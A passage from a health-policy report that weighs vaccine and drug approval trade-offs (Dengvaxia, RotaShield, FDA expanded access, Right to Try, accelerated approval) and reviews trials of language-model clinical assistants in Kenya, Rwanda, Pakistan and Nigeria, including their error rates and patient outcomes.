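Multiplying each risk by the number of children out of 100 who face it gives a total of 250 without the vaccine and 72 with it, a fall of 71%. The vaccine adds about 20 to the total for children who had never had dengue and subtracts 197 for the others, so it prevents about ten severe cases for each one it causes. With these risks, it would do more harm than good overall only if more than about 64% of the children had never been infected.

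The estimate of the harm is imprecise. In the relevant age group, the trial data are compatible with anything from half the normal risk of severe dengue to more than twelve times that risk. The increase in risk was statistically significant when the researchers included younger children, so it is probably real. Flasche and colleagues also had to assume that children given one or two doses faced the same risks as those given all three.

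The public reaction was out of proportion to these numbers. Many people blamed the vaccine for any severe dengue in a vaccinated child, although Flasche and colleagues estimated that it caused only about 28% of those cases, and nobody could tell which ones. Trust in other vaccines also fell. A court acquitted the former health secretary Janette Garin and other officials of graft and misuse of public funds over the purchase only in October 2026, as Laqui reported in *Sandiganbayan acquits Garin in Dengvaxia vaccine case* (2026). Laqui's *Doctors file perjury raps vs Tony Leachon over Dengvaxia testimony* (2026) reports that Garin and other doctors filed perjury complaints over testimony in the affair two months later. Officials elsewhere who saw this would have good reason to avoid new vaccines, including ones that save many more children than they harm.

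More information would have been far more useful for Dengvaxia than for RotaShield. Hardly any plausible result from an African trial would have reversed the medical case for RotaShield. For Dengvaxia, taking blood samples from every trial participant before the first dose could have revealed the danger to children who had never had dengue sooner. WHO now recommends testing children first and vaccinating only those who have had dengue. This keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the harm, though the tests cost money and are sometimes wrong.

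An AI tool could have the same kind of hidden fault. It might, for example, help most patients but give worse advice to those who describe their symptoms in a minority language. A trial that reported only the average result would not show this. Researchers would have to record each patient's language from the start, as Sanofi should have recorded past infections.

### Whether poorer countries should accept more risk

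Weijer called it "imperialistic" to apply the American decision on RotaShield to countries where rotavirus killed so many children. A defender of this view can deny that it lowers the standard. The standard in every country is that a product should do more good than harm to the people who receive it, but whether a product meets that standard depends on the alternatives available there.

Bhan and Green add two conditions before officials may accept a known harm. The product must work in the place concerned, and there must be no less objectionable way to get the same benefit. Their example is the oral polio vaccine, which occasionally causes paralysis but remained India's main vaccine for mass campaigns. They also argue that officials should consider affordability, because a slightly riskier vaccine that reaches every child can save more lives than a safer one that few countries can buy.

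Testing whether a product works locally also raises the problem of what to give the comparison group. In 1994 a trial showed that a long course of the drug zidovudine cut the rate at which mothers passed HIV to their babies from about 25% to 8%. The treatment cost around $800 and required a drip during labour, so most women in poor countries couldn't get it. Researchers then tested shorter, cheaper courses against a placebo in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean. In 1997 Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of the American consumer group Public Citizen objected that the researchers were leaving babies exposed to a deadly infection that researchers knew how to prevent, and called for a single international standard.

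Defenders of the trials replied that health ministries needed to know how much better the short course was than no treatment, which comparing it with the long course would not have shown. Suppose that 14% of babies caught HIV with the short course and 8% with the long one. The short course would be well worth buying if 25% would have caught it without treatment, but nearly useless if only 15% would have. Untreated infection rates varied from place to place, partly because of differences in breastfeeding, so including an untreated group was the clearest way to measure the benefit. The women in that group received no less than they would have outside the trial.

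The critics' best reply is that researchers have duties to the people in their care that they don't have to everyone else. The sponsors could have paid for the long course for their own participants, and earlier studies already gave some idea of the infection rate without treatment. In 1998 a trial in Thailand found that a short course cut transmission by half, and researchers soon stopped using placebos in such trials.

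The defenders were probably right about which comparison was most informative, but that doesn't show the information was worth the infections. The need for a placebo also weakens once an affordable treatment exists. Public Citizen later made the same objection to a placebo-controlled trial of a new rotavirus vaccine in India, when two effective vaccines were already on the market. In trials of AI tools like Penda's, the comparison group usually gets ordinary care, and so far nobody is withholding a tool proven to benefit patients. If one tool is shown to benefit them, researchers testing the next will face the same dispute.

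Another argument for accepting weaker products starts from consent. Suppose a company would do nothing wrong by staying out of a poor country, but it decides to offer a product there. The product wouldn't meet a rich country's standards but would still make patients better off, and they accept it knowing its faults. It seems odd to say that the company behaves worse by helping these patients a little than by ignoring them. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called this the nonworseness claim, which holds that a beneficial, consensual transaction can't be morally worse than no transaction.

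A case from the philosopher Joe Horton suggests that the claim is too strong. Two children are trapped in a collapsing building, and you can rescue them only by losing both arms. You may refuse, but if you go in and can save both as easily as one, it would be wrong to save only one. Doing nothing would not be wrong, even though saving one child is better for that child and worse for nobody. A company that enters a poor country and leaves a fault it could easily fix is in a similar position.

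Defenders of the claim can reply that this is a reason to fix the product rather than ban it, since a ban leaves both children in the building. The gatekeeper could instead make approval depend on fixing the fault, unless the cost would drive the company away. The claim also relies on conditions that often don't hold. Filipino parents couldn't consent to a risk of Dengvaxia that nobody had told them about, and the loss of trust in vaccines affected families who had never been offered it.

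Someone could accept all these numbers and still object that a gatekeeper who approves RotaShield kills some children, while one who refuses it only lets others die. Psychologists treat omission bias as an error, but many philosophers defend a moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Most people think, for example, that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with that patient's organs.

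RotaShield differs from the surgeon's case because the vaccine would have protected the same children it put at risk. Nobody could know before vaccination which child would be harmed, and in the poor country the vaccine would have cut each child's risk of death by about half. A parent who cared only about their own child would therefore have had reason to accept it.

The same defence works for Dengvaxia only while nobody can tell which children have had dengue. Once a test exists, vaccinating everyone without testing harms an identifiable group to save money and effort, which is closer to the surgeon's case.

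Refusing a product can be more than just allowing harm. A donor who doesn't fund a vaccine is like someone who fails to throw a rope to a drowning child, while a regulator who forbids its sale is more like someone who stops another person from throwing one. The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore excuses the donor more than the regulator.

The strongest evidence for the worry about second-class protection comes from the generic drug makers that Ahonkhai and colleagues studied. They often sent applications with serious gaps to WHO, yet usually met the stricter standards of rich countries because they gave those markets priority. A lower standard for poor countries might therefore have led to worse medicines as well as more of them. The threshold formula treats harm and benefit as fixed, but companies can change both in response to what a gatekeeper requires.

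Defenders of flexibility can answer that equal standards don't guarantee equal protection. The American decision on RotaShield spared children in poor countries a small risk from the vaccine but left them exposed to a much larger one from rotavirus.

Each side has a point about a different part of the standard. How much risk is acceptable should depend on what people would get otherwise. But a developer should still disclose known faults and run cheap tests in the local language, even where the alternatives are poor.

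Monitoring is harder to settle because it matters more where nobody else will catch a tool's errors, yet a poor country may be least able to provide it. WHO advised countries not to delay rotavirus vaccines even if they couldn't yet monitor side effects. That was sensible for vaccines that large trials had shown to be effective and very safe. The same advice would be much riskier for an AI tool whose effect on patients nobody has measured.

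## Access before approval: expanded access and its relatives

A gatekeeper can also let some people use a product before deciding whether everyone may. Expanded access lets seriously ill patients who have no good alternative use an unapproved medical product outside a trial. American doctors have obtained drugs this way informally since the 1970s, and the FDA created a formal system in 1987 in response to HIV/AIDS, according to *Role of CTSA institutes and academic medical centers in facilitating preapproval access*.

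### How a request works

Suppose an oncologist has a patient whose cancer no longer responds to any approved drug and who can't join a trial. The oncologist has read about a promising drug in phase II, the middle stage of testing, when a few dozen to a few hundred patients take it. She first asks the manufacturer to provide it. If the company agrees, it gives her a letter that lets her use the data it sent to the FDA in her own application. The application form takes about 45 minutes to complete. An ethics board reviews the treatment plan and checks that the patient will give informed consent, though the FDA can let one board member do this alone.

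Treatment can start 30 days after the FDA receives the form, or sooner if the agency allows it. In an emergency, the doctor can get permission by phone and treat the patient at once. The doctor then has five working days from the start of treatment to notify the ethics board, and 15 working days from the FDA's permission to send in the paperwork (Reagan-Udall Foundation, *Expanded Access*, 2026). She also has to report adverse events and, when treatment ends, send the FDA a summary of the results.

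The law sets four conditions for every request:

1. The patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease.
2. No comparable or satisfactory alternative is available.
3. The potential benefit justifies the potential risks.
4. Supplying the drug won't interfere with the trials needed for its approval.

The FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2026) defines a serious disease as one that substantially affects day-to-day functioning. A short illness that goes away by itself usually doesn't count.

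Companies and doctors can also request a drug for a group of patients, and the FDA asks for more evidence as the group gets larger. The figures in this table come from the GAO's *Investigational New Drugs* (2017).

| Type of request | Main extra requirement | Requests, 2012–15 | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient, emergency | The drug is probably no riskier than the disease | 2,451 | 99.4% |
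| One patient, not an emergency | The same | 3,047 | 99.0% |
| Intermediate group | Enough safety evidence to justify a trial of that size, and some sign that the drug may work | 204 | 95.1% |
| Widespread treatment | Controlled trials under way or finished, a company seeking approval, and clinical evidence that fits the severity of the disease | 51 | 100% |

### What a 99% approval rate leaves out

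The FDA allowed 5,697 of these 5,753 requests, or 99%, and typically answered emergency requests within a day. The rate has hardly changed since. The FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* show that it allowed 17,806 of 17,964 new single-patient applications from 2019 to 2023. More than a third of those were emergency requests to its biologics centre in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. That centre allowed 690 of its 736 non-emergency requests, or 94%.

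The FDA's review can still improve a treatment it allows. The agency often has confidential trial data that the patient's doctor has never seen. Jonathan Jarow and colleagues at the FDA studied ten years of requests and looked closely at a random sample of 150 that were not emergencies. In 11% of them, the FDA had recommended changes to the dose, the safety monitoring or the consent form.

But the approval rate shows very little about how many patients can get a drug. The company decides first, and the FDA can't overrule it. If the company says no, the doctor has nothing to submit, so the refusal never appears in the FDA's statistics. Suppose 1,000 patients meet the conditions and doctors request a drug for 200 of them. If companies agree to 100 requests and the FDA allows 99, the FDA's approval rate is 99%, but fewer than 10% of the eligible patients get a drug.

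Nobody knows how many requests manufacturers refuse, but the nine that the GAO questioned gave several reasons for refusing. Early in testing, a company may have made only enough of the drug for its trial. Patients who can be sure of getting the drug may not want to join a trial that could give them a placebo. Companies also fear that if a very ill patient dies outside the trial, the FDA will halt the drug's development.

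That last fear seems exaggerated. Mezher (2017), in *30 Percent of Drugs Used in Expanded Access Programs are Later Approved*, reports that adverse events led the FDA to halt development only twice in a decade with almost 11,000 requests, and that both drugs later resumed testing. Still, even a temporary halt could be disastrous for a small company with one drug.

Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, tried to make its decisions fairer by sending anonymised requests to an outside panel of doctors, ethicists and patient representatives. In the second half of 2015, the panel recommended approving 60 of 76 requests, and Janssen approved all 60. Even at a company making this effort, the panel did not support about a fifth of the requests it received.

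Some doctors never request expanded access. A few people the GAO interviewed thought even the simplified form and website could confuse doctors and patients who had never made a request. A clinic in an underserved setting would probably have little experience with requests and few staff to help with the paperwork.

### Whether the drugs turned out to work

Early access helps patients only if the drug works, and estimates of how often that happens depend on which drugs researchers count. Jarow and colleagues examined 321 FDA decisions on new drugs from 2010 to 2016. About 90 of the drugs (28%) had been available through expanded access, and the FDA approved 84% of those, compared with 76% of the others. The first group is small enough that the difference could easily be due to chance. Companies may also be more willing to share drugs they expect to succeed.

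These figures leave out every drug that a company abandoned before the FDA could make a decision. The FDA officials whose paper Mezher describes started from the requests instead. They identified 408 drugs that patients had received permission to use between 2010 and 2014. The FDA had approved only 122 of them (30%) by September 2015, not always for the disease in the request, and some of the rest were still in testing. However, 64% of the requests were for drugs that the FDA later approved, because patients concentrated on a few promising ones. *Characterizing expanded access and compassionate use programs for experimental drugs* puts the approval rate at 76% for drugs in publicly registered programmes.

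The success rate is this high partly because expanded access usually comes late. *Availability of Investigational Medicines* looked at 92 programmes for drugs the FDA later approved and found that about 70% began within six months of the company's application to sell the drug. By then, trials had already produced much of the evidence on safety and benefit.

### Attempts to widen access

The AIDS epidemic led to a more generous system called the parallel track, which became federal policy in 1992. People with HIV who couldn't join a trial and had no good treatment could take an experimental drug while the trials continued. More than 10,000 people received stavudine this way. The programme randomly assigned them to one of two doses, so it also produced a fair comparison between the doses, though not between stavudine and no treatment.

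*Going “social” to access experimental and potentially life-saving treatment* describes how Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old with head and neck cancer, campaigned for access to the experimental drug Erbitux and died without it in June 2001. Her supporters founded the Abigail Alliance, which sued the FDA, arguing that terminally ill patients had a constitutional right to buy drugs that had passed phase I, the first stage of human testing, which mainly checks safety in 20 to 80 people. A three-judge panel agreed in 2006, but the full appeals court reversed the decision in August 2007, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

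The FDA approved Erbitux for head and neck cancer in 2006, which makes the delay look worse, although nobody can know whether the drug would have helped Burroughs. But most drugs that have only passed phase I are never approved. By the GAO's figures, about 63 of every 100 drugs that enter phase I pass it, and about 10 eventually win approval, so a drug that has just passed has roughly a 15% chance of approval.

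For a dying patient, a 15% chance that a drug works may be enough to justify taking it. If the benefit of a drug that works (B) is 8 and the harm of one that doesn't (H) is 1, the drug is worth taking when its chance of working is above 1 / (1 + 8), or about 11%. The Alliance therefore had a reasonable case about risk, but winning would not have required any company to sell the drug.

The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets patients with a life-threatening disease bypass the FDA and ethics boards to take a drug that has passed phase I, if they have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial. Here too, the company can refuse to provide the drug. The Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* notes that the law also limits how the FDA can use data on these patients' outcomes. This may reassure companies, but it also means doctors and regulators learn less from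 each treatment.

President Trump, who signed the Right to Try law, says it has saved thousands of lives. *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) found nothing to support this. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs for the period from 2018 to 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024. The summary doesn't count patients, so the number of people treated is unknown. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 14% had tried to use Right to Try and 46% had tried expanded access.

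If the FDA had been the main obstacle, removing it should have led to many more treatments. Large companies had little reason to use the new route, because they would need the FDA's approval later and valued its advice on safety. The law's supporters can fairly say that the campaign made more doctors aware of expanded access and pushed the FDA to simplify its form. Congress is now considering a version for treatments designed for a single patient (Rossmann, 2026, *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill*).

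### Approval before the final trial

Accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, goes further than any of these routes because the company can sell the drug to everyone with the disease. The FDA bases its decision on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better.

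Many of these trials finish late or fail. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff reported in 2024 that of 46 uses of cancer drugs granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, only 20 had shown a benefit to patients in a confirmatory trial. Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, got accelerated approval in 2011. A larger trial found in 2019 that it didn't work, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

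A company that is already selling its drug has little to gain from a trial that might end the sales. In 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA require companies to start the confirmatory trial before approval. A health ministry should likewise require a trial to start before it gives an AI tool provisional permission, and should decide in advance which results would end that permission.

*The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* proposes conditional clearance for AI that reads medical images. It argues that regulators could be stricter than they have been with drugs, because this software can provide feedback on its accuracy as radiologists use it. That is plausible when a radiologist or a later test can confirm what the image showed. Accuracy is much harder to check for a tool that gives advice in a clinic but receives no information on whether the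 patient recovered.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Expanded access already covers some medical devices. The FDA received 428 device requests in 2019 and 845 in 2023, and approved nearly all of those it fully reviewed. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* describes similar routes in France, Italy and Belgium. These programs are a precedent for letting a doctor use an unapproved device for one patient, and medical software could in principle qualify.

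The comparison with expanded access works best for something like a single consultation. Suppose a clinical officer is treating a critically ill child whose symptoms she doesn't recognise, and she can't reach a doctor. She asks an unapproved AI model for advice and judges the answer herself. The need is serious, there is no good alternative and the parents have consented. A tool like AI Consult fits the comparison less well because it runs at every visit.

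Most patients in primary care aren't seriously ill by the FDA's definition. A child's fever, for example, usually passes without treatment. The clinic can't limit the tool to serious cases, because the tool is partly meant to identify which children have pneumonia. The case for taking a chance is weaker here than for a dying patient, who has little to lose from a bad drug, because bad advice could badly hurt a child who would otherwise have recovered. If B stays at 8 and H rises from 1 to 4, the threshold rises from 11% to 33%, and a 15% chance of benefit is no longer enough.

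It is also less clear whether patients have a satisfactory alternative. A cancer patient who qualifies for expanded access has run out of approved treatments, whereas a child with pneumonia usually needs an ordinary antibiotic that the clinician might fail to prescribe. Cheaper measures than AI might help, as simple reminders and other improvements seem to have done at Penda before it had AI Consult. Where nobody has tried such measures, a gatekeeper can't assume that AI is the only way to improve care.

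Consent is harder still. The oncologist can spend an hour explaining one drug to one patient, but a busy clinic can't do that at every visit. A parent who refused the tool might have no other clinic nearby. Some of the people at risk never visit the clinic. If the tool leads to unnecessary antibiotic use, resistant bacteria can spread to neighbours. If it refers too many patients to hospital, others wait longer for a bed.

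Clinics don't ask each patient before adopting a new guideline or textbook, even though these also affect everyone, and the clinician still makes the decision. These are good reasons not to require a signed form at every visit, but somebody still needs to represent the patients. A local ethics board or community council could approve the tool's use, and the clinic could tell patients about it and let them decline. That would be weaker than individual consent, so the evidence of safety should be stronger than for a single dying patient.

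Reporting could in principle be easier with software, which can record every piece of advice automatically. Expanded access is only a modest model for reporting, because its main purpose is treatment, not research. The FDA told the GAO that it had used the safety data in only a few approval decisions, since these treatments lack the controls of a trial. But the data can be valuable. For dinutuximab, a drug for a childhood cancer, the FDA considered safety data from 793 patients in expanded access alongside a randomised trial of 226, according to a presentation on the National Academies website.

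A gatekeeper needs more than a log of an AI tool's advice. The log might record that the tool advised an officer to withhold an antibiotic, but not that the child died at home a week later. The clinic would have to phone or visit families to find out. It would also need a comparison group, since some children get worse whatever advice the officer receives.

An AI developer can change a model after a clinic has permission to use it, a problem that did not arise under expanded access. The model's performance can also drift as patients and working habits change. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) therefore calls for continual monitoring and for update procedures fixed in advance. A ministry could authorise a particular version and list which changes the developer may make freely and which need a new test. This only works if the developer keeps the old version available while a change is being tested.

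The condition about protecting trials matters even more for AI than for drugs. A small supply of a new drug limits how many people a company can expose to it, but copying software costs almost nothing, so a tool can spread from one clinic to a thousand before anyone has followed up the first patients. Shortage is rarely a good reason to refuse access to AI, although computing costs and support for clinics still impose some limits. Developers can still refuse, and some do by releasing a model only to selected users.

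The FDA's expanded access rules for groups are a better guide for AI tools used at every visit than its rules for single patients, because the group rules require more evidence as more people face the risk. Sensible rules for AI might let a clinical officer consult an unapproved model about one desperate case with little formality, but require safety data before a clinic uses it routinely and a controlled trial before a whole country does.

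The low cost of copying software can also help the trial. A drug company short of supplies may have to choose between the patients in its trial and the patients outside it, but a ministry can give software to as many clinics as it likes. Giving the tool to every clinic at once would leave no similar clinics for comparison, so the ministry can start with a randomly chosen half and give it to the rest once the results are in. Many patients then get early access, and the ministry can still find out whether the tool helps them.

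## Trials of language-model assistants in clinics with few doctors

Penda Health and outside researchers ran a trial of roughly this kind in 2025, except that they randomised clinicians instead of clinics. It was one of the first randomised trials anywhere to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Most other studies of AI assistants rely on process measures, which record what clinicians did or wrote. Even when a clinical officer writes down the right diagnosis and prescribes the right drug, a child can still end up in hospital a week later.

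So far, the benefits of these assistants have looked smaller the closer researchers got to patient outcomes.

### Written questions and invented patients

In Rwanda, community health workers with narrow training provide much of the first care people get. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues asked 101 of these workers to record the questions they would ask an expert about typical patients. The workers submitted 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda, and nurses accepted 5,609. Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses wrote answers, and five language models generated others. Experts then scored the answers to a random sample of 524 questions on 11 criteria, each from 1 to 5.

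All five models outscored the local clinicians on every criterion. The best model, Google's Gemini-2, scored 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners on average. When the questions were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, four models scored about 0.15 points lower and the fifth produced nothing usable. A model's answer cost less than half a US cent, compared with $5.43 for a general practitioner's, although consulting fees probably inflated the latter. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports similar results from Kenya.

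The scoring may have favoured the models' style. The clinicians' scores suffered most from omissions, and the evaluators seemed to prefer long, structured answers. The questions were also unusually good, which is a bigger limitation. The researchers had taught the health workers to include the patient's age, symptoms and history, and the nurses discarded questions that lacked the information needed for a sound answer. A health worker who doesn't notice that a baby is breathing fast won't mention it, so neither a doctor nor a model can take it into account.

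Vignettes, which are written descriptions of patients, have the same limitation. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 Pakistani physicians had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes. All had taken a course on language models, but only a randomly chosen group could consult one during the test. LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran the trial, says the model was GPT-4o, which Penda also used. Graders scored the diagnoses each physician considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The average score was 71% with the model and 43% without it.

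An earlier American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave GPT-4 to a randomly chosen group of its 50 physicians and found no significant benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without. The Pakistani physicians may have done better with AI because of their training. They also scored much lower than the Americans without AI, so they may have had more room to improve, although their cases may have been harder. The trials can't separate these explanations, because every physician in the Pakistani trial had the training.

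In both countries, the model working alone scored higher than the physicians who could consult it, by 11.5 percentage points in Pakistan and 16 in the United States. The physicians must therefore have failed to ask for some good advice or rejected it. These scores don't show that a clinic would do better without the physician, because whoever writes a vignette has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts.

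### Errors in Penda's records

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed records of 1,469 real visits made to Penda's clinics between July and September 2024, when officers still had to press a button to get advice from AI Consult. The physicians judged 99% of the advice to be in line with local guidelines. About 3% of the responses contained invented or clinically wrong information. In one, the model misread "FGC", the officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

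The physicians also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%), and considered 37 of these (2.5% of all responses) a major safety concern. Penda's own small audit of the same version had found no unsafe responses, a result consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The rate of major concerns is within that limit, but the total rate is not. Penda's team may have let minor problems pass, or the outside physicians may have been stricter. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the tool based only on the internal audit would have underestimated how often it gave potentially harmful advice.

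Korom and colleagues studied the second version, which runs automatically, across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed records from clinicians with and without the tool and found that those with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

These figures imply that, without the tool, about a third of visits involved a diagnostic error and more than half a treatment error. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* suggests that these high error rates, together with a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors, may have inflated the benefit. The errors that became less common included wrong diagnoses and unsuitable drugs, but also missing patient education and follow-up plans. An officer who told a mother when to come back but didn't write it down could therefore look worse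 than one who typed the advice when the tool prompted it but never told her.

In Penda's routine follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference could easily be due to chance. Employees of Penda and OpenAI carried out most of the study, so an independent trial was an important next step.

### The randomised trial

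In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, 52 clinical officers had AI Consult and 51 did not. Between April and July 2025, they saw 9,691 patients who agreed to take part. Research assistants who didn't know which officers had the tool phoned the patients three and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a bad prescription or death. Kenyan family physicians, who also didn't know which officers had the tool, decided which events counted as treatment failures.

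Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than in the other group (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). But the main analysis, which adjusts for differences between clinics and between officers, gave an odds ratio of 0.77, meaning that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

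The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because the two groups drew their patients from different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the other. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If the clinics that supplied most of the AI patients had higher failure rates for other reasons, the AI group was at a disadvantage from the start. This invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

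| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 32 of 1,400 (2.3%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures in each clinic, yet the AI group has a higher failure rate overall because most of its patients came from the clinic with sicker people. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Randomisation tends to even out such differences, but the researchers randomised only 103 officers, each with about 90 patients, so a few busy officers in a clinic with sicker patients could skew the totals. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, though it depends on a statistical model to separate the effect of the tool from the effects of the clinic and the officer.

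The trial's estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The 14 results are therefore not independent, and they support the tool less strongly than 14 independent results would.

The best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, or ten fewer per 1,000. The benefit is probably modest and may be zero, but the trial doesn't show that the tool is useless, because a reduction of ten per 1,000 is within the range.

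The model costs four cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000 patients, so a modest benefit could still be worth having. If it prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, each one costs $8 to prevent. Officers with the tool also spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, which would more than pay for the model, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance. The four cents also doesn't cover building the tool or coaching clinicians to use it.

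The trial's results may not reflect some real benefits, because many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does and the consequences of a mistake may take longer than two weeks to appear. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer thought he had a cold until AI Consult prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had sent him home, his cold might have cleared up within 14 days, and the visit might have counted as a success under the trial's definition.

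The process measures were better, as in the earlier study. When the panel reviewed 2,000 records, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool, and the results for diagnosis were similar. But the researchers found little sign of change in the specific decisions they checked. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Officers diagnosed high blood pressure and child malnutrition about as often in both groups. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so they could have missed a moderate improvement.

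### What the trial says about safety

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. This is encouraging, but the sample would not include problems the tool missed, such as a child with pneumonia who was given a green light.

Among the patients in the main analysis, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other group went to hospital or died. With so few events, the data are compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds of these outcomes to almost a doubling. If the tool almost doubled the odds, roughly three more patients per 1,000 would go to hospital or die, or about three more a day at Penda's volume.

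Independent reviewers examined the serious events and found none that the tool had caused. This kind of review can catch an obviously dangerous instruction, but it would probably miss a small increase in a common problem, such as the increase in heart attacks caused by Vioxx.

To show that a treatment is safe enough, researchers usually run a non-inferiority test, in which they decide in advance how much extra harm would be acceptable and then check whether the data rule out anything worse. The trial had no such test and was too small to detect rare harms. Its abstract calls the tool "safe", but the discussion more accurately cautions against treating the lack of a difference as evidence that the two groups were equally safe. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

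### Checking the advice against the patient

A study in Nigeria helps explain why better records might not mean better care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, worked with 21 community health extension workers at two private clinics in Kano. These workers train for three years, mainly in outreach and basic care, and are sometimes the main provider in rural public clinics. Each of the 660 patient visits went as follows:

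1. The health worker questioned the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it or left it alone.
3. A physician examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.
5. The physician rated the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which.

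Because the physician treated everyone, no patient depended on the model's advice. This resembles the "lab learning" Gans describes, in which a gatekeeper can discover harm before anyone adopts the system.

In response to the advice, the health workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of their plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the tests in 33%. They said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

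The physicians who had seen the patients disagreed. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and that share fell by only about one percentage point after the model's advice. The revised plans were two to three percentage points less likely to leave out a needed drug or instruction, down from around 40%, but they included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

Three academic physicians then reviewed the written records for 59 of the patients, two for each patient. Abaluck and colleagues had picked patients whose original plans looked especially harmful or whose two plans differed a lot in quality, so these cases aren't typical. But both sets of doctors rated the same plans:

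| Effect of AI on plans for the same 59 patients | Academic physicians reading records | Physicians who saw the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | 16 points lower | 4 points lower (not significant) |
| Plans that risked long-term harm | 8 points lower | 7 points lower (not significant) |
| Revised plan judged less harmful than the original | 25 points more often than the reverse | 7 points less often than the reverse (not significant) |

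Much of the disagreement involved patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The researchers had instructed the model to treat this as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease, but its responses included it anyway. One sample response recommended that the health worker recheck a reading of 163/107 before giving a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. The advice looks medically sound from the written record, but a physician who had met the patient might have thought that treating her blood pressure wouldn't solve the problem she came in with, or that she was unlikely to keep taking the medication.

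The academic physicians had more training, so they may have been right about the long-term risk. The clinic physicians' judgment was also imperfect, as they had ordered a test for only four of the 49 patients whose blood tests suggested anaemia. The sample is also small, so the effect they saw could be larger than the table suggests.

Laboratory tests, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, gave mixed results. After the model's advice, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saved money. They also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and each set found one case. About 11% of all patients screened for anaemia had it, so testing 27 patients at random would be expected to find about three cases. Overall, the advice did not significantly increase how many patients with these three conditions would have received the right treatment.

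The study also has limits. It took place in the dry season, when malaria was rare, and the health workers knew that a physician would treat the patient whatever they wrote. It measured decisions rather than whether patients recovered. But a physician who has examined the patient can notice things the health worker overlooked, which a reviewer with only the health worker's notes may miss.

### How well clinicians filter the advice

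When Penda's leadership rolled out AI Consult, it relied partly on clinicians having the final say. This safeguard works only if clinicians are more likely to reject bad advice than good advice, and the evidence that they are is weak.

In Nigeria, the model made nearly four suggestions per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used another model, GPT-5, to compare each suggestion with the physician's own plan. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither. The health workers were only slightly more likely to follow suggestions that would have brought their plan closer (37%) than those that would have moved it further away (34%).

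In one case, a health worker received advice from the model to make sure the malaria test was positive before giving treatment, but removed the test from the plan and kept the drug. The patient did have malaria, so the mistake would have done no harm, but the same mistake could harm a patient without malaria.

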